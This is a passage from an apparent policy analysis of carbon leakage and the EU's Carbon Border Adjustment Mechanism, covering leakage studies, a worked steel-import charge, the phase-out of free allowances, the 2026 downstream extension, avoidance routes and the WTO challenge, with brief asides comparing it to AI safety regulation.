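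The null results are good evidence that the policy as a whole, a modest carbon price combined with free allowances, reduced European companies' emissions without moving much production abroad, at least within several years. They can't show whether the free allowances were necessary, or what would happen at the more recent allowance prices of €60–100. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues claim only that "modest differences in carbon prices" don't cause leakage. Even their data contain some sign that leakage might begin at higher prices, although the pattern isn't statistically significant.

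Some evidence suggests that free allocation was more generous than necessary. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti used their model of company behaviour to predict what companies would have done at €30 an allowance, and separately without free allowances. They conclude that the lost investment was too small to justify the compensation on its own. This is a model's prediction, though, about a policy Europe had not yet tried.

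Low carbon leakage under Europe's free allowances is also a poor guide to what the rivals of developers bound by an AI safety requirement will do if those developers receive no compensation.

### Studies that find more leakage

Research on other policies, and on years with higher carbon prices, finds leakage more often. Aichele and Felbermayr studied the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, under which some industrialised countries agreed to limit their emissions, by comparing trade flows between countries with and without such commitments. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, the study found that the commitments reduced exports by 14% and raised the carbon embedded in imports from countries without commitments by 8%, mostly in industries such as metals, cement and paper. The 8% is an increase in imported carbon, not a leakage rate, and like other estimates from trade flows, it may overstate the rise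 in foreign production.

Böning, di Nino and Folger summarise their study for the European Central Bank in *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*. They compared emissions from 2005 to 2018 across regulated and unregulated industries, inside and outside the EU. They estimate that the EU's emissions trading system cut EU emissions by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year. But the same industries' global emissions rose, which they interpret as leakage that offset the European cuts.

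This effect would be far larger than other researchers have found, and the study's design leaves it open to doubt because a building boom in Asia would also raise global emissions from cement and steel, whatever Europe did. The researchers adjust for trends in each industry, but this works only if the adjustment captures the boom.

Two international organisations have published average leakage rates based on observed data. Misch and Wingender (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, found 25%, according to IISD. In *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) found 13% for heavy industry.

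The OECD study is especially useful because it covers years when carbon prices rose quickly. It uses data on aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries. Teusch reports that the average carbon price they faced rose sevenfold between January 2015 and December 2021, and the average gap in carbon prices between trading partners grew by more than 350%. A $1 increase in the price of a tonne of CO2 reduced emissions at cement and steel plants by 1.3%. Additional emissions through trade offset about 13% of the domestic cuts. Teusch and colleagues call the 13% a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so it is rougher than the 1.3%, but it is close to the simulated averages and well short of the collapse that opponents of carbon pricing predict. The data end just as EU allowances were becoming much more expensive.

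A later OECD paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, by Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, estimates leakage for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The average rate across country–sector pairs is 14%, but the median is only about 3%, because a minority of pairs with very high rates pull up the average. The highest rates occur in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals.

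Leakage also depends on the type of policy. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and their carbon intensity, while clean-technology subsidies and rules that don't work through prices tended to make imports less carbon-intensive. An AI safety requirement is closer to a rule than to a tax, but this evidence is about factories and their suppliers, so we can infer little about AI from it.

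Leakage can also show up in the emissions from what a country consumes. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* reports that after governments introduce carbon taxes, these emissions fall by less than emissions inside the country, as one would expect if imports replaced some domestic production. But the consumption estimates aren't statistically significant, so they add little to the evidence from the trade studies.

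### Why some policies leak much more than the average

Leakage can be high for electricity. Power stations in a group of north-eastern US states need allowances under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, but stations in neighbouring states don't. A kilowatt-hour from Pennsylvania is as good as one from New York, the power lines already exist, and a station with spare capacity can increase its output within hours. Chen and colleagues report that Fell and Maniloff (2018) found the policy increased imports from gas-fired stations outside the region.

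These imports shifted a smaller share of emissions than of electricity output, because gas emits less CO2 than coal. If gas stations that emit 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour replaced all the lost output of coal stations that emit 1 tonne, the leakage rate would be 40%. Falling gas prices also caused some of the switch from coal to gas, so researchers have to separate the effects of two changes that occurred together.

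Chen and colleagues cite a simulated rate of 45% for California's carbon market, which also faces competition from power stations in other states. In another model, leakage is 42% before including the coal that the United States exports instead of burning. With those exports and higher gas production abroad, the total could exceed 100%.

Oil is nearly as easy to substitute, which helps explain why, in the central estimates of Prest and colleagues, leakage cancels half or more of the gross emissions savings from drilling limits.

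Steel and cement production moves less readily, since companies seldom abandon a working plant and foreign mills may need years to expand. Shipping is also expensive relative to the value of a heavy, cheap product such as cement. Suppose a cement plant emits 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement and pays €70 per tonne of CO2. Its carbon cost is €42 per tonne of cement. A foreign plant with the same production costs can't undercut it if delivery to the same customer costs €50 per tonne. If the carbon price rises to €100, the first plant's carbon cost becomes €60 and the foreign plant can undercut it. Leakage may therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly once the carbon cost per tonne of product exceeds the cost of transport. Chen and colleagues note that most models leave out transport costs.

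Leakage is more likely when a policy covers a small area, because more of the alternatives lie outside it. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates that an economy-wide carbon tax in Denmark alone would have a leakage rate of about 70%, which it attributes to the EU's climate policies. A shared cap on emissions can cause such leakage. When a Danish power station emits less, it needs fewer allowances, and a station in another country can buy the spare ones and emit more, offsetting the Danish reduction without any factory moving.

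Across the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the carbon price had almost no relationship with the leakage rate. China's pilot trading systems had an average price of only about $5 a tonne over a four-year study period, yet regulated companies moved emissions to sister companies outside the pilot areas and invested more elsewhere. Moving work to another province is presumably easier than moving it from Germany to Turkey. In Tokyo and Saitama, Japan, by contrast, companies under local trading systems also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, perhaps because they used the same energy-saving methods everywhere.

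## How the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism works

Regulation (EU) 2023/956, since amended, established the EU's border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). At first, importers only had to report the emissions from producing their goods. Since 1 January 2026 they have owed a charge on those emissions, although they can't pay it until February 2027. The charge starts low because EU producers still receive nearly all of their free emissions allowances, and it will rise as the EU withdraws those allowances.

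### One shipment of steel

Suppose that in March 2026 a company in Antwerp imports 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil, the sheet steel used in pipes, cars and machinery. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists the covered goods as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Customs officers identify these goods by product code, and the list includes coil but not a washing machine made from it.

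The company must register as an authorised CBAM declarant. *EU CBAM* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that customs officers allowed a grace period until the end of March, and that since 1 April only authorised declarants may bring covered goods into the EU. Under a 2025 amendment, a company that imports no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year is exempt from the mechanism, unless the goods are electricity or hydrogen. The European Commission estimated that this would exempt about 90% of importers but still cover about 99% of the emissions, because a few large traders bring in most of the steel and cement.

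Next, the company needs to know how much CO2 the foreign mill emitted to make the coil. The mill counts the emissions from its own furnaces and from making inputs such as iron. Steel producers leave out the emissions from generating the electricity they buy, but cement and fertiliser producers have to include them. An accredited independent verifier then checks the figures. If the mill emitted 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil, the shipment's embedded emissions are 2,000 tonnes.

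The company pays for only part of the 2,000 tonnes, because an EU mill would receive some of its allowances for free. In this example, the company subtracts 1,365 tonnes to match those free allowances and owes one CBAM certificate for each of the remaining 635 tonnes.

The company can also subtract any carbon price already paid abroad, net of rebates. If the mill paid €20,000 under its own country's carbon tax (the price of about 265 certificates), the company would owe about 370 certificates instead of 635. The rest of the example assumes that the mill paid no carbon price.

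### Buying the certificates

The European Commission sets the certificate price at the average auction price of EU allowances to keep the charge in line with the EU's own carbon price. Its *Price of CBAM certificates* lists €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. The 635 certificates therefore cost €47,854, or about €48 per tonne of coil.

The certificate price depends on when the goods arrive, not on when the importer buys the certificates. It was €75.28 in the second quarter, according to the Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates*, and rose to €82.32 in the third, according to Crane's Turkish article *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026). The same coil would have cost about €52 a tonne in certificates if it had arrived in August. The Commission will publish the fourth-quarter price on 4 January 2027 and then switch to weekly prices for 2027 imports.

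*European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026), written for the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL, gives the remaining dates. Certificate sales open on 1 February 2027. By 30 September the company must declare its 2026 imports and surrender its certificates. It has until 31 October to ask the authorities to buy back any surplus, and on 1 November the Commission cancels whatever is left.

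From 2027, importers must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions embedded in the goods they have imported since January. This limits the shortfall an importer can build up before the September deadline.

Unlike the allowances that EU plants trade, CBAM certificates can't be sold from one company to another, and there is no limit on how many the authorities will issue. CBAM therefore puts a price on the emissions in imports but doesn't cap them.

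### The free-allocation deduction

The charge on each tonne of a good, before any deduction for carbon prices paid abroad, is:

charge = (embedded emissions − free share × benchmark) × certificate price

The benchmark is the number of allowances per tonne of product that an EU plant would have received for free before CBAM. The EU derives benchmarks from the most efficient 10% of plants, as Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out of balance*, a brief from the German research institute Öko-Institut. The free share is the percentage of that allocation still in place, which is 97.5% in 2026. With a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, the first-quarter calculation is:

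(2.0 − 0.975 × 1.4) × €75.36 = 0.635 × €75.36 = €48

With no free allocation left, the importer would pay for the full 2.0 tonnes, which comes to €151.

The 1.4 is rounded from 1.37, the benchmark the Commission published in December 2025 for coil from a blast furnace. Using the exact figure makes the first-quarter charge €50. The benchmark for steel made by melting scrap is far lower because that process emits much less. The EU also updated its emissions trading benchmarks in June 2026, so the exact deduction may change a little.

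The deduction depends on the benchmark, not on what the foreign mill emits, so the mill still has a reason to cut its emissions. If it cuts them from 2.0 to 1.5 tonnes per tonne of coil, its customer saves 0.5 × €75.36, or about €38 per tonne of coil. The saving is the same whether the free share is 97.5% or zero.

### When nobody has measured the emissions

An importer must use default values if it can't get verified figures, perhaps because the mill has never measured its emissions or won't share them. The Commission sets these values for each product and country of origin and adds a mark-up, which for steel is 10% in 2026 and rises to 30% from 2028.

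Using these values can be expensive. In *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, Smith gives the first-quarter charge on one type of Indian hot-rolled coil as €254.13 per tonne. Dividing by the certificate price gives about 3.4 certificates per tonne of coil. Adding back the free-allocation deduction gives assumed emissions of about 4.7 tonnes per tonne of coil, more than twice those of the mill in the example. Nick Ogilvie of CarbonChain, which sells carbon-accounting software, thinks using actual emissions figures could reduce the charge to about a fifth, or about €51, which corresponds to emissions of roughly 2 tonnes.

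The high default gives exporters a strong reason to measure their emissions. If the Commission used each country's true average, mills cleaner than average would submit their own figures, while dirtier mills would stay silent and pay too little. A default well above the average means fewer mills gain from staying silent. But a clean mill without the staff or equipment to document its emissions pays as if it were dirty.

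### Why the charge rises as free allocation falls

CBAM is meant to replace free allocation as Europe's protection against leakage, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes. The EU can't switch from one to the other whenever it likes, because an import charge and free allowances protect the same sales.

An EU mill that also emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil receives 1.365 free allowances per tonne in 2026 and has to buy the other 0.635, so it pays €48, the same as the importer. If the importer had to pay for all of its emissions now, it would pay €151, and the EU mill would have a €103 per tonne advantage for steel that is no cleaner. Foreign governments could fairly call that protectionism. If the EU instead ended free allocation without charging imports, the EU mill would pay €151 and its foreign rival would pay nothing, which would encourage leakage.

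So EU law uses the same percentage for both. Each year it reduces the free allowances that EU plants receive and the deduction that importers can claim. The table applies the current legal timetable to the example, holding the certificate price at €75.36 and the benchmark at 1.4:

| Year | Free share | Charge per tonne of coil |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €48 |
| 2027 | 95% | €50 |
| 2028 | 90% | €56 |
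| 2029 | 77.5% | €69 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €96 |
| 2031 | 39% | €110 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €123 |
| 2033 | 14% | €136 |
| 2034 | 0% | €151 |

The charge rises by only €8 in the first two years, then by about €40 between 2028 and 2030. Until then, free allocation will still provide most of EU producers' protection, and importers will pay only a fraction of the full charge.

### The proposal to slow the timetable

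The timetable was still law in early December 2026, but the Commission wants to slow it down. On 17 July it proposed returning 15% of the withdrawn free allocation from 2028 and ending free allocation for CBAM industries in 2038 instead of 2034. The International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum for governments with carbon markets, summarises the plan in *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). EU leaders hope for an agreement by the end of March 2027.

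According to Graichen and colleagues, the free share would be 7 percentage points higher than under current law in 2030 and 13 points higher in 2033. From 2034 to 2037 it would stay at 15% rather than fall to zero. The importer in the example would then pay €135 per tonne of coil in 2034 instead of €151. Graichen and colleagues estimate that plants making CBAM goods would receive 201 million free allowances in 2031–35, compared with 95 million under current law. Part of the increase comes from a looser overall cap on emissions, which the Commission proposed at the same time.

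From 2031, companies would also have to meet conditions to receive free allowances. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), they would have to invest an amount equal to the value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. They would receive 80% of the allowances when regulators approved their plans and the rest after showing results. A company that moved production out of the EU would have to give allowances back. This last condition targets relocation directly, while ordinary free allocation only makes it cheaper to stay.

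Industry groups argue that they need a more gradual transition. The climate campaign group Sandbag disagrees, arguing that CBAM already lets EU steelmakers charge higher prices, so extra free allowances are at least partly redundant (Neder 2026, *EU ETS amendments*). The price of flat steel rose by €13 a tonne in January 2026, which was more than steelmakers' net carbon costs. The free allocation that iron and steel plants lost in 2026 was worth about €230 million, less than the €776 million that iron and steel projects have received from the EU's Innovation Fund.

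The price rise is suggestive, but one month of steel prices is weak evidence because demand and other trade barriers also affect them. A higher price within the EU also doesn't help a mill that exports most of its steel, because CBAM doesn't refund the carbon price on exports. Sandbag's argument is stronger for mills that sell mainly in Europe. The Commission's proposal would help both kinds of mill, and Peter Liese, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the reform, has also proposed more free allocation.

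### The deal of 1 December 2026

A charge on steel but not on steel products gives manufacturers a reason to leave the EU. A company that makes shelves in Poland from imported steel pays the charge through its supplier. A rival in Turkey can make the same shelves from the same steel and ship them to Poland without paying the charge. The EU would then lose the shelf factory as well, with no benefit to the climate.

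To close this gap, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, provisionally agreed to extend CBAM to 417 "downstream" products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced the agreement on 1 December. The extension will apply from 1 January 2028 if both institutions formally adopt the text. The Commission had proposed about 180 products and Parliament 457, according to *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026). On average, steel and aluminium make up almost 80% of the content of the added products.

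Negotiators chose the products by three criteria:

- Carbon-related costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost.
- Imports supply at least 10% of the EU market.
- Production of the good causes at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions.

The 5% test removes most complex goods. Suppose a set of warehouse shelves costs €800 to make and contains 0.4 tonnes of steel. At the full €151 per tonne of steel, the carbon cost is €60, or 7.5% of the total, so the shelves pass. A machine that costs €20,000 and contains 2 tonnes of steel has a carbon cost of €302, or 1.5%, and fails. Its maker has little to gain from moving abroad to avoid the charge.

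The Commission expects the annual value of covered imports to rise from about €111 billion to €265 billion. Covered emissions will probably rise by a smaller proportion, because finished products usually embody less carbon per euro than raw steel.

The deal also strengthens the Commission's powers against abuse, including harmful resource shuffling, in which exporters send their existing low-carbon output to Europe and the rest elsewhere (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). The Commission's original proposal included stricter reporting, so that officials could trace goods and catch importers who understate emissions.

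However, the deal will also let the EU exempt goods from CBAM temporarily in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that harm its internal market, or when prices stay high. Parliament had rejected this "emergency brake" in September. Ogilvie told Silva that negotiators restored it on the condition that prices must first rise 62% above the five-year average import price and stay there for six months. The EU could then use it for up to one year in every ten.

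That high threshold should reassure investors who need the charge to last. But a company building a low-carbon steelworks in Europe now has to consider that the EU could suspend the import charge when steel prices are highest, which is when the steelworks would expect to earn the most.

### A charge on goods, measured in tonnes

CBAM applies to the good and its emissions, not to the exporting country's climate policy. Suppose two mills in the same country sell steel coil to Europe. One emits 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil, and the other emits 2.5. At the first-quarter price, customers owe about €10 per tonne for the first mill's coil and €86 for the second's. The second mill can reduce its customers' bill by installing a cleaner furnace, even if its government has no climate policy. A tariff on everything from that country would charge both mills' customers the same and give neither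 mill a reason to cut emissions.

The country of origin still affects the charge, because default values vary by country and a carbon price paid there reduces the bill. Countries that belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it, such as Norway and Switzerland, are exempt. Britain will probably join them. Silva (2026), in *Free allocation alignment underpins UK-EU mutual CBAM accord*, reports that the United Kingdom will exempt EU goods from its own border charge from 1 January 2027, and that the EU plans to exempt British goods a year later. Producers in exempt countries pay nothing at the EU border, however high their emissions, but they face a carbon price at home.

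CBAM also matches the carbon cost that EU producers already bear, so it can't be stricter than the EU's own policy. If allowances fell to €4, as they did in 2013, even the full charge on the coil would be only €8 a tonne. A government that wants to use a mechanism like this to impose a high carbon price on foreign producers has to impose one on its own producers first.

The mechanism depends on a unit that officials can measure and compare, the tonne of emissions. A verifier can estimate a furnace's emissions from the fuel and ore that went in, so the EU can apply the same price per tonne to a mill in India and one in Germany. A similar mechanism for AI would be much harder to apply because regulators have no agreed unit of risk.

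Even for carbon, measurement gets harder as products get more complex. A steel mill can measure the emissions from its own furnaces, but a maker of farm machinery may buy hundreds of parts from suppliers in several countries, who buy their steel from someone else. Shortly before the December deal, industry groups for farm machinery, municipal equipment, cars and car parts asked the EU to phase in the new products. They warned that without reliable data from suppliers, importers would have to use default values that may overstate emissions. These companies have an interest in delay, but the Indian coil shows that default values can be costly even for a product with a short supply chain.

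## What border charges achieve and what gets around them

In a detailed model of the steel and aluminium trade, a European border charge removes just over a quarter of the extra emissions that Europe's carbon price causes abroad. Much of the rest remains because foreign producers can send their cleanest output to Europe and because European exporters still lose sales in other markets. Researchers can't yet check these estimates against trade data because importers won't pay the first charges until February 2027. The charge may also have led other governments to price carbon sooner, though this is harder to show than the charge's supporters suggest.

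### A model of steel and aluminium plants

Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, built their model from data on the output, costs, capacity and emissions of 153 aluminium smelters and 892 steel mills, which include nearly all the world's large plants. They estimated a demand elasticity of −0.93 and a supply elasticity of 0.60.

In the model, each plant sells wherever it earns most after paying for its carbon. Suppose steel sells for $1,020 a tonne in Europe and $1,000 elsewhere, and Europe charges $100 per tonne of CO2. A foreign mill that emits 0.1 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel keeps $1,010 if it sells in Europe, so it sells there. A mill that emits 2 tonnes would keep $820, so it sells elsewhere. As dirty metal leaves the European market, the price rises in Europe and falls in other countries.

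The researchers simulated a carbon tax of $100 a tonne, first in Europe alone (the EU, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and then in Europe and China together. China makes about half of the world's steel and 58% of its aluminium. Other countries charge nothing in the simulations. The leakage rates below follow from the model's emissions figures, in millions of tonnes (Mt):

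| Who taxes carbon | Border charge? | Emissions cut inside | Emissions added outside | Leakage rate | Global cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | No | 24.8 Mt | 7.7 Mt | 31% | 17.1 Mt |
| Europe | Yes | 24.0 Mt | 5.6 Mt | 23% | 18.5 Mt |
| Europe and China | No | 378.5 Mt | 38.5 Mt | 10% | 340.0 Mt |
| Europe and China | Yes | 362.8 Mt | 29.4 Mt | 8% | 333.4 Mt |

When Europe acts alone, the border charge reduces the emissions added elsewhere by 28%. The carbon tax on its own raises metal prices everywhere by 0.41%, which encourages foreign plants to produce more. With the border charge, prices rise by 1.22% in Europe but only 0.33% elsewhere.

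Adding China to the coalition makes far more difference than adding a border charge. It cuts the leakage rate from 31% to 10% and makes the global reduction in emissions about 20 times as large. Once China has joined, the border charge slightly shrinks that reduction, because higher prices inside the coalition lead its plants to produce more.

The border charge does little to protect European producers' profits. It reduces what the carbon tax costs them by about 4%, from $23.1 billion to $22.1 billion. Free allowances have protected them much better, by lowering the carbon price they effectively pay to about $25. Clausing and colleagues estimate that European producers lose $17 billion when the allowances end and get back $1 billion from the border charge. Most of the lost profit goes to European governments as tax revenue, however, and governments could return some of it without weakening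 the carbon price.

The model was also used to test whether border charges encourage other countries to tax carbon. If China joins Europe in taxing carbon, its economy loses $19.7 billion without border charges and $18.2 billion with them, leaving aside any benefit to the climate. Dividing these losses by the extra reduction in global emissions gives about $61 and $58 per tonne of CO2. So if China valued the avoided emissions at $60 a tonne, it would join only if there were border charges, but at $40 it would stay out either way.

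These are short-run results, since the main simulations hold each plant's capacity and emissions per tonne fixed. The simulations also count emissions from electricity, which CBAM leaves out for steel and aluminium.

### Trade before and after January 2026

Importers knew for years that the charge was coming, so they could have stocked up in advance. *Beyond the Green Facade* (Jaiswal, Khaitan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using EU imports from 68 countries between 2018 and 2023. It compared steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers with other goods from the same country, before and after the Commission proposed the charge in July 2021. Within three quarters, imports of the covered goods from emerging markets had risen by 42–49% relative to the other goods. The paper found no clear change for the 11 advanced economies in the sample.

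The study attributes the rise to early buying, which is hard to believe because the charge was more than four years away and few companies would store steel or fertiliser for that long. It also measures imports in euros rather than tonnes, and the prices of metals and fertilisers rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. It controls for price changes common to all goods, but not for a jump in the price of steel alone.

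Shipping data also gave no strong evidence that importers rushed to buy just before the charge began, analysts at S&P Global wrote in a note of 14 January 2026. EU imports of steel and fertilisers fell in the first week of the year and appeared to recover in the second. SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* reports that customs systems validated 10,483 declarations for covered goods in that first week, with Turkey, China and India among the top exporters. The declaration process evidently worked, but two weeks of data after a holiday can't show whether trade has shifted.

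Figures for the whole of 2026 may not show much either, because the €48 charge on the earlier shipment of coil is only about 5% of a typical steel price. A stronger test will come around 2030, when the charge on the same coil should be twice as high, unless the EU slows the timetable.

### Ways round the charge

The cheapest way to avoid the charge is resource shuffling, which means sending cleaner steel to Europe without changing how any steel is made. Suppose a country has two mills that each make a million tonnes of steel a year. One emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the other 2.5, and each sends half its steel to Europe. After the charge begins, the clean mill sends all its steel to Europe and the dirty mill sells all of its steel elsewhere. The emissions from making Europe's imported steel fall from 1.5 million tonnes to 0.5 million, but the two mills together still emit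 3 million tonnes.

Exporters could supply much of the steel Europe imports by redirecting clean steel that is already being made, without building any cleaner furnaces. In the data that Clausing and colleagues use, electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, made 558 million tonnes of steel in 2023, about four times Europe's entire consumption. They emitted an average of 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, compared with 2.4 for steel made from iron ore. However, some buyers, such as carmakers, need steel made from ore, and shipping costs limit how far steel can travel.

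Regulators could prevent shuffling within a country by charging every mill there for the country's average emissions, so that swapping customers would save nothing. Clausing and colleagues find that this works as well as charging each plant for its own emissions. But their main simulations hold each plant's emissions fixed and so miss the main drawback, which is that a mill charged at the national average gains almost nothing by becoming cleaner. When they separately simulate future growth and assume that the carbon price makes new plants 10% cleaner, the global reduction in emissions grows by 40%. That is a good reason to keep charging for actual emissions, as the EU does, and to deal with shuffling separately.

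Companies can also avoid the charge by shipping finished goods instead of materials, like the Turkish shelf-maker in the earlier example. The EU charges for imported steel but not for imported cars, as Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*. A car containing a tonne of steel would avoid at most €151 at the first-quarter price, which is too little to justify moving a car factory. From 2028, the extension to 417 products will cover the goods whose makers have the most to gain from avoiding the charge, but companies making products just outside the new list will still have some reason to move.

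Some exporters may understate their emissions. If a mill emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coil but declares 1.6, its customer saves €30 per tonne of coil at the first-quarter price, or about €30,000 on a 1,000-tonne shipment. Verifiers are meant to catch this, but they have to check plants in dozens of countries.

Importers can also exploit default values. Campolmi and colleagues warn that they could re-route goods through "clean" third countries. Suppose a trader ships Indian coil with a default of 4.7 tonnes through a country whose default is 2.0, and falsely declares that it was made there. The trader saves about €200 a tonne, far more than the typical charge per tonne on coil whose emissions are honestly measured.

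The charge does not protect EU producers' sales in other markets, because they get no refund on exports. Suppose a Spanish and a Turkish steelmaker compete for a customer in Egypt. Once free allocation ends, the Spanish company will pay about €151 in carbon costs on each tonne, while the Turkish company will pay only what Turkey charges. Campolmi and colleagues find that most leakage comes from lost exports. In their model, raising the EU's carbon price from $15 to $105 increases the average industry's imports by 11% and cuts its exports by 9.4%.

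### An adjustment that needs no emissions data

Campolmi and colleagues propose a "leakage border adjustment", which would offset the effect of the EU's carbon price on trade rather than charge for embedded emissions. Suppose the EU imports 100,000 tonnes of ceramic tiles a year, and a higher carbon price would raise this to 111,000. The EU would set a tariff on tiles just high enough to keep imports at 100,000. An export subsidy could restore lost exports in the same way.

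To calculate the tariff for an industry, officials would need four figures:

- the share of EU purchases that EU producers supply
- how strongly demand for imports responds to their price
- how strongly foreign supply responds to price
- how much output depends on energy.

None of these requires inspecting foreign plants. Every country would face the same tariff on a given product, so exporters would gain nothing from shuffling or misdeclaring emissions. The tariffs would average 1.3% and the export subsidies 3.7%.

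The researchers compared this proposal with other policies in a model of 131 manufacturing industries, using the same rise in the EU's carbon price:

| Policy | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|
| No border adjustment | 0.85% |
| CBAM on its original few industries | 0.87% |
| Leakage tariff | 0.97% |
| Leakage tariff and export subsidy | 1.28% |
| CBAM on all industries, with accurate emissions data | 1.43% |

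CBAM looks much weaker in this model than in the one by Clausing and colleagues, mainly because theirs covers only steel and aluminium. Most of the industries in this model were outside CBAM, so the charge can't prevent leakage from them.

A serious drawback of the leakage tariff is that foreign mills would have little reason to cut emissions, since they would pay the same whatever they emitted. Their governments would also have little reason to price carbon, since doing so would earn no discount. The EU would also have to defend its estimates of how buyers and suppliers respond to prices against industries with a strong incentive to dispute them.

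Most of the proposal's benefit comes from the export subsidy, which is also its weakest part legally. Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting.

### Whether the charge spreads carbon pricing

In *The European Union’s CBAM* (2024), Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz think the evidence of leakage is too thin to justify the charge, but they credit the charge with speeding up carbon pricing among the EU's trading partners. IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track* (2026) calls the charge the "initial spark" of a worldwide surge in carbon pricing.

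The EU's border charge could plausibly encourage other governments to price carbon. If importers owed the EU €100,000 on steel from a Turkish mill, Turkey could charge the mill €100,000 for the same emissions and keep the money. The importers would then owe the EU nothing, and the steel would cost no more in Europe than before. But a normal carbon price would also raise the cost of what the mill sells at home. When Clausing and colleagues revised their paper in August 2025, the EU had not settled whether a carbon price on exports alone could be deducted from the border charge. If it could, a government could collect the revenue without pricing most of its industry's emissions.

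Several governments have taken steps to price carbon since the EU proposed its border charge in 2021. India adopted rules for a carbon credit trading scheme in 2023, and Britain announced its own border charge that December. Brazil passed a law creating a national carbon market in December 2024. In March 2025, China announced that it would extend its carbon market to steel, aluminium and cement, and in July Turkey passed a climate law that provides for emissions trading.

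Timing alone is weak evidence, because most of these countries had started earlier. China announced its national carbon market in 2017 and always meant to extend it to heavy industry. The industries it chose match the EU's list, but China would probably have chosen steel and cement anyway because they emit so much CO2. Brazil's 2009 climate law already provided for a carbon market, and India has had tradable energy-efficiency targets for factories since 2012. Britain has clearly copied the border charge, but it already priced carbon.

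The case is strongest for Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU and so has more revenue to gain. Officials in several countries have also cited the EU's charge as a reason for pricing carbon. Their statements are some evidence of its influence, although a government may also find it convenient to blame the EU for an unpopular tax. A better test would compare similar countries with different exposure to the charge, to see whether the more exposed ones priced carbon sooner.

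The charge has probably led some countries to price carbon sooner, especially those that depend on the EU market, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the worldwide growth in carbon pricing. The number of new schemes also overstates its influence, because many of them set low prices. A price of €5 a tonne in the exporting country takes only €5 off a charge of about €75.

### The case at the World Trade Organization

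Russia brought the first formal WTO challenge to CBAM in May 2025, calling it a trade restriction imposed "under the pretext of climate policy" (S&P Global, *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown*, 2025). The EU refused talks while Russia was at war with Ukraine, and opposed Russia's first request for a panel of judges in July 2026. The WTO set up the panel on 25 September (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026). India reserved the right to take part as a third party (Business Standard, *India reserves third-party rights in Russia-EU CBAM trade dispute in WTO*, 2026). So did Thailand and others, for a total of 18 members by bangkokbiznews' count (*‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*, 2026, in Thai).

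WTO members must treat all their trading partners equally, treat imports no worse than domestic goods, and keep import duties below agreed ceilings. The EU maintains that CBAM is even-handed, since producers everywhere face the same price for the same emissions. WTO law also allows exceptions for conserving natural resources, provided a country doesn't use them to discriminate arbitrarily.

The default values are harder to defend than the basic charge. Russia is challenging them, along with the rules for calculating and verifying emissions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns*. When nobody has measured their emissions, two identical tonnes of coil can face different charges because they come from different countries. The EU can reply that importers may always submit verified figures, but that reply is weaker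 when a mill can't find or afford a verifier.

Russia also argues that free allocation is an illegal export subsidy, because a sector's exports count towards its leakage score. This argument looks weak. The score also counts imports, so a sector can qualify while exporting little, and a company gets no more allowances for a tonne sold abroad than for one sold at home.

The panel has not yet ruled, and its ruling may not settle the dispute. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, so the losing side can block the ruling by filing an appeal that can't be heard. The EU has also suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026). The panel's reasoning would still matter to India and the other third parties, which could bring cases of their own.

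### Fairness and retaliation

Many developing countries see border charges as "green protectionism", according to participants at a February 2026 conference of officials and experts (Wilton Park, *International solutions to carbon leakage*, 2026). These countries argue that the charges hinder their industrialisation and ignore the UN climate convention's principle that richer countries should carry more of the burden. Carbon prices can be hard for a government with few staff to run, and these countries also want the EU to give credit for other climate policies.

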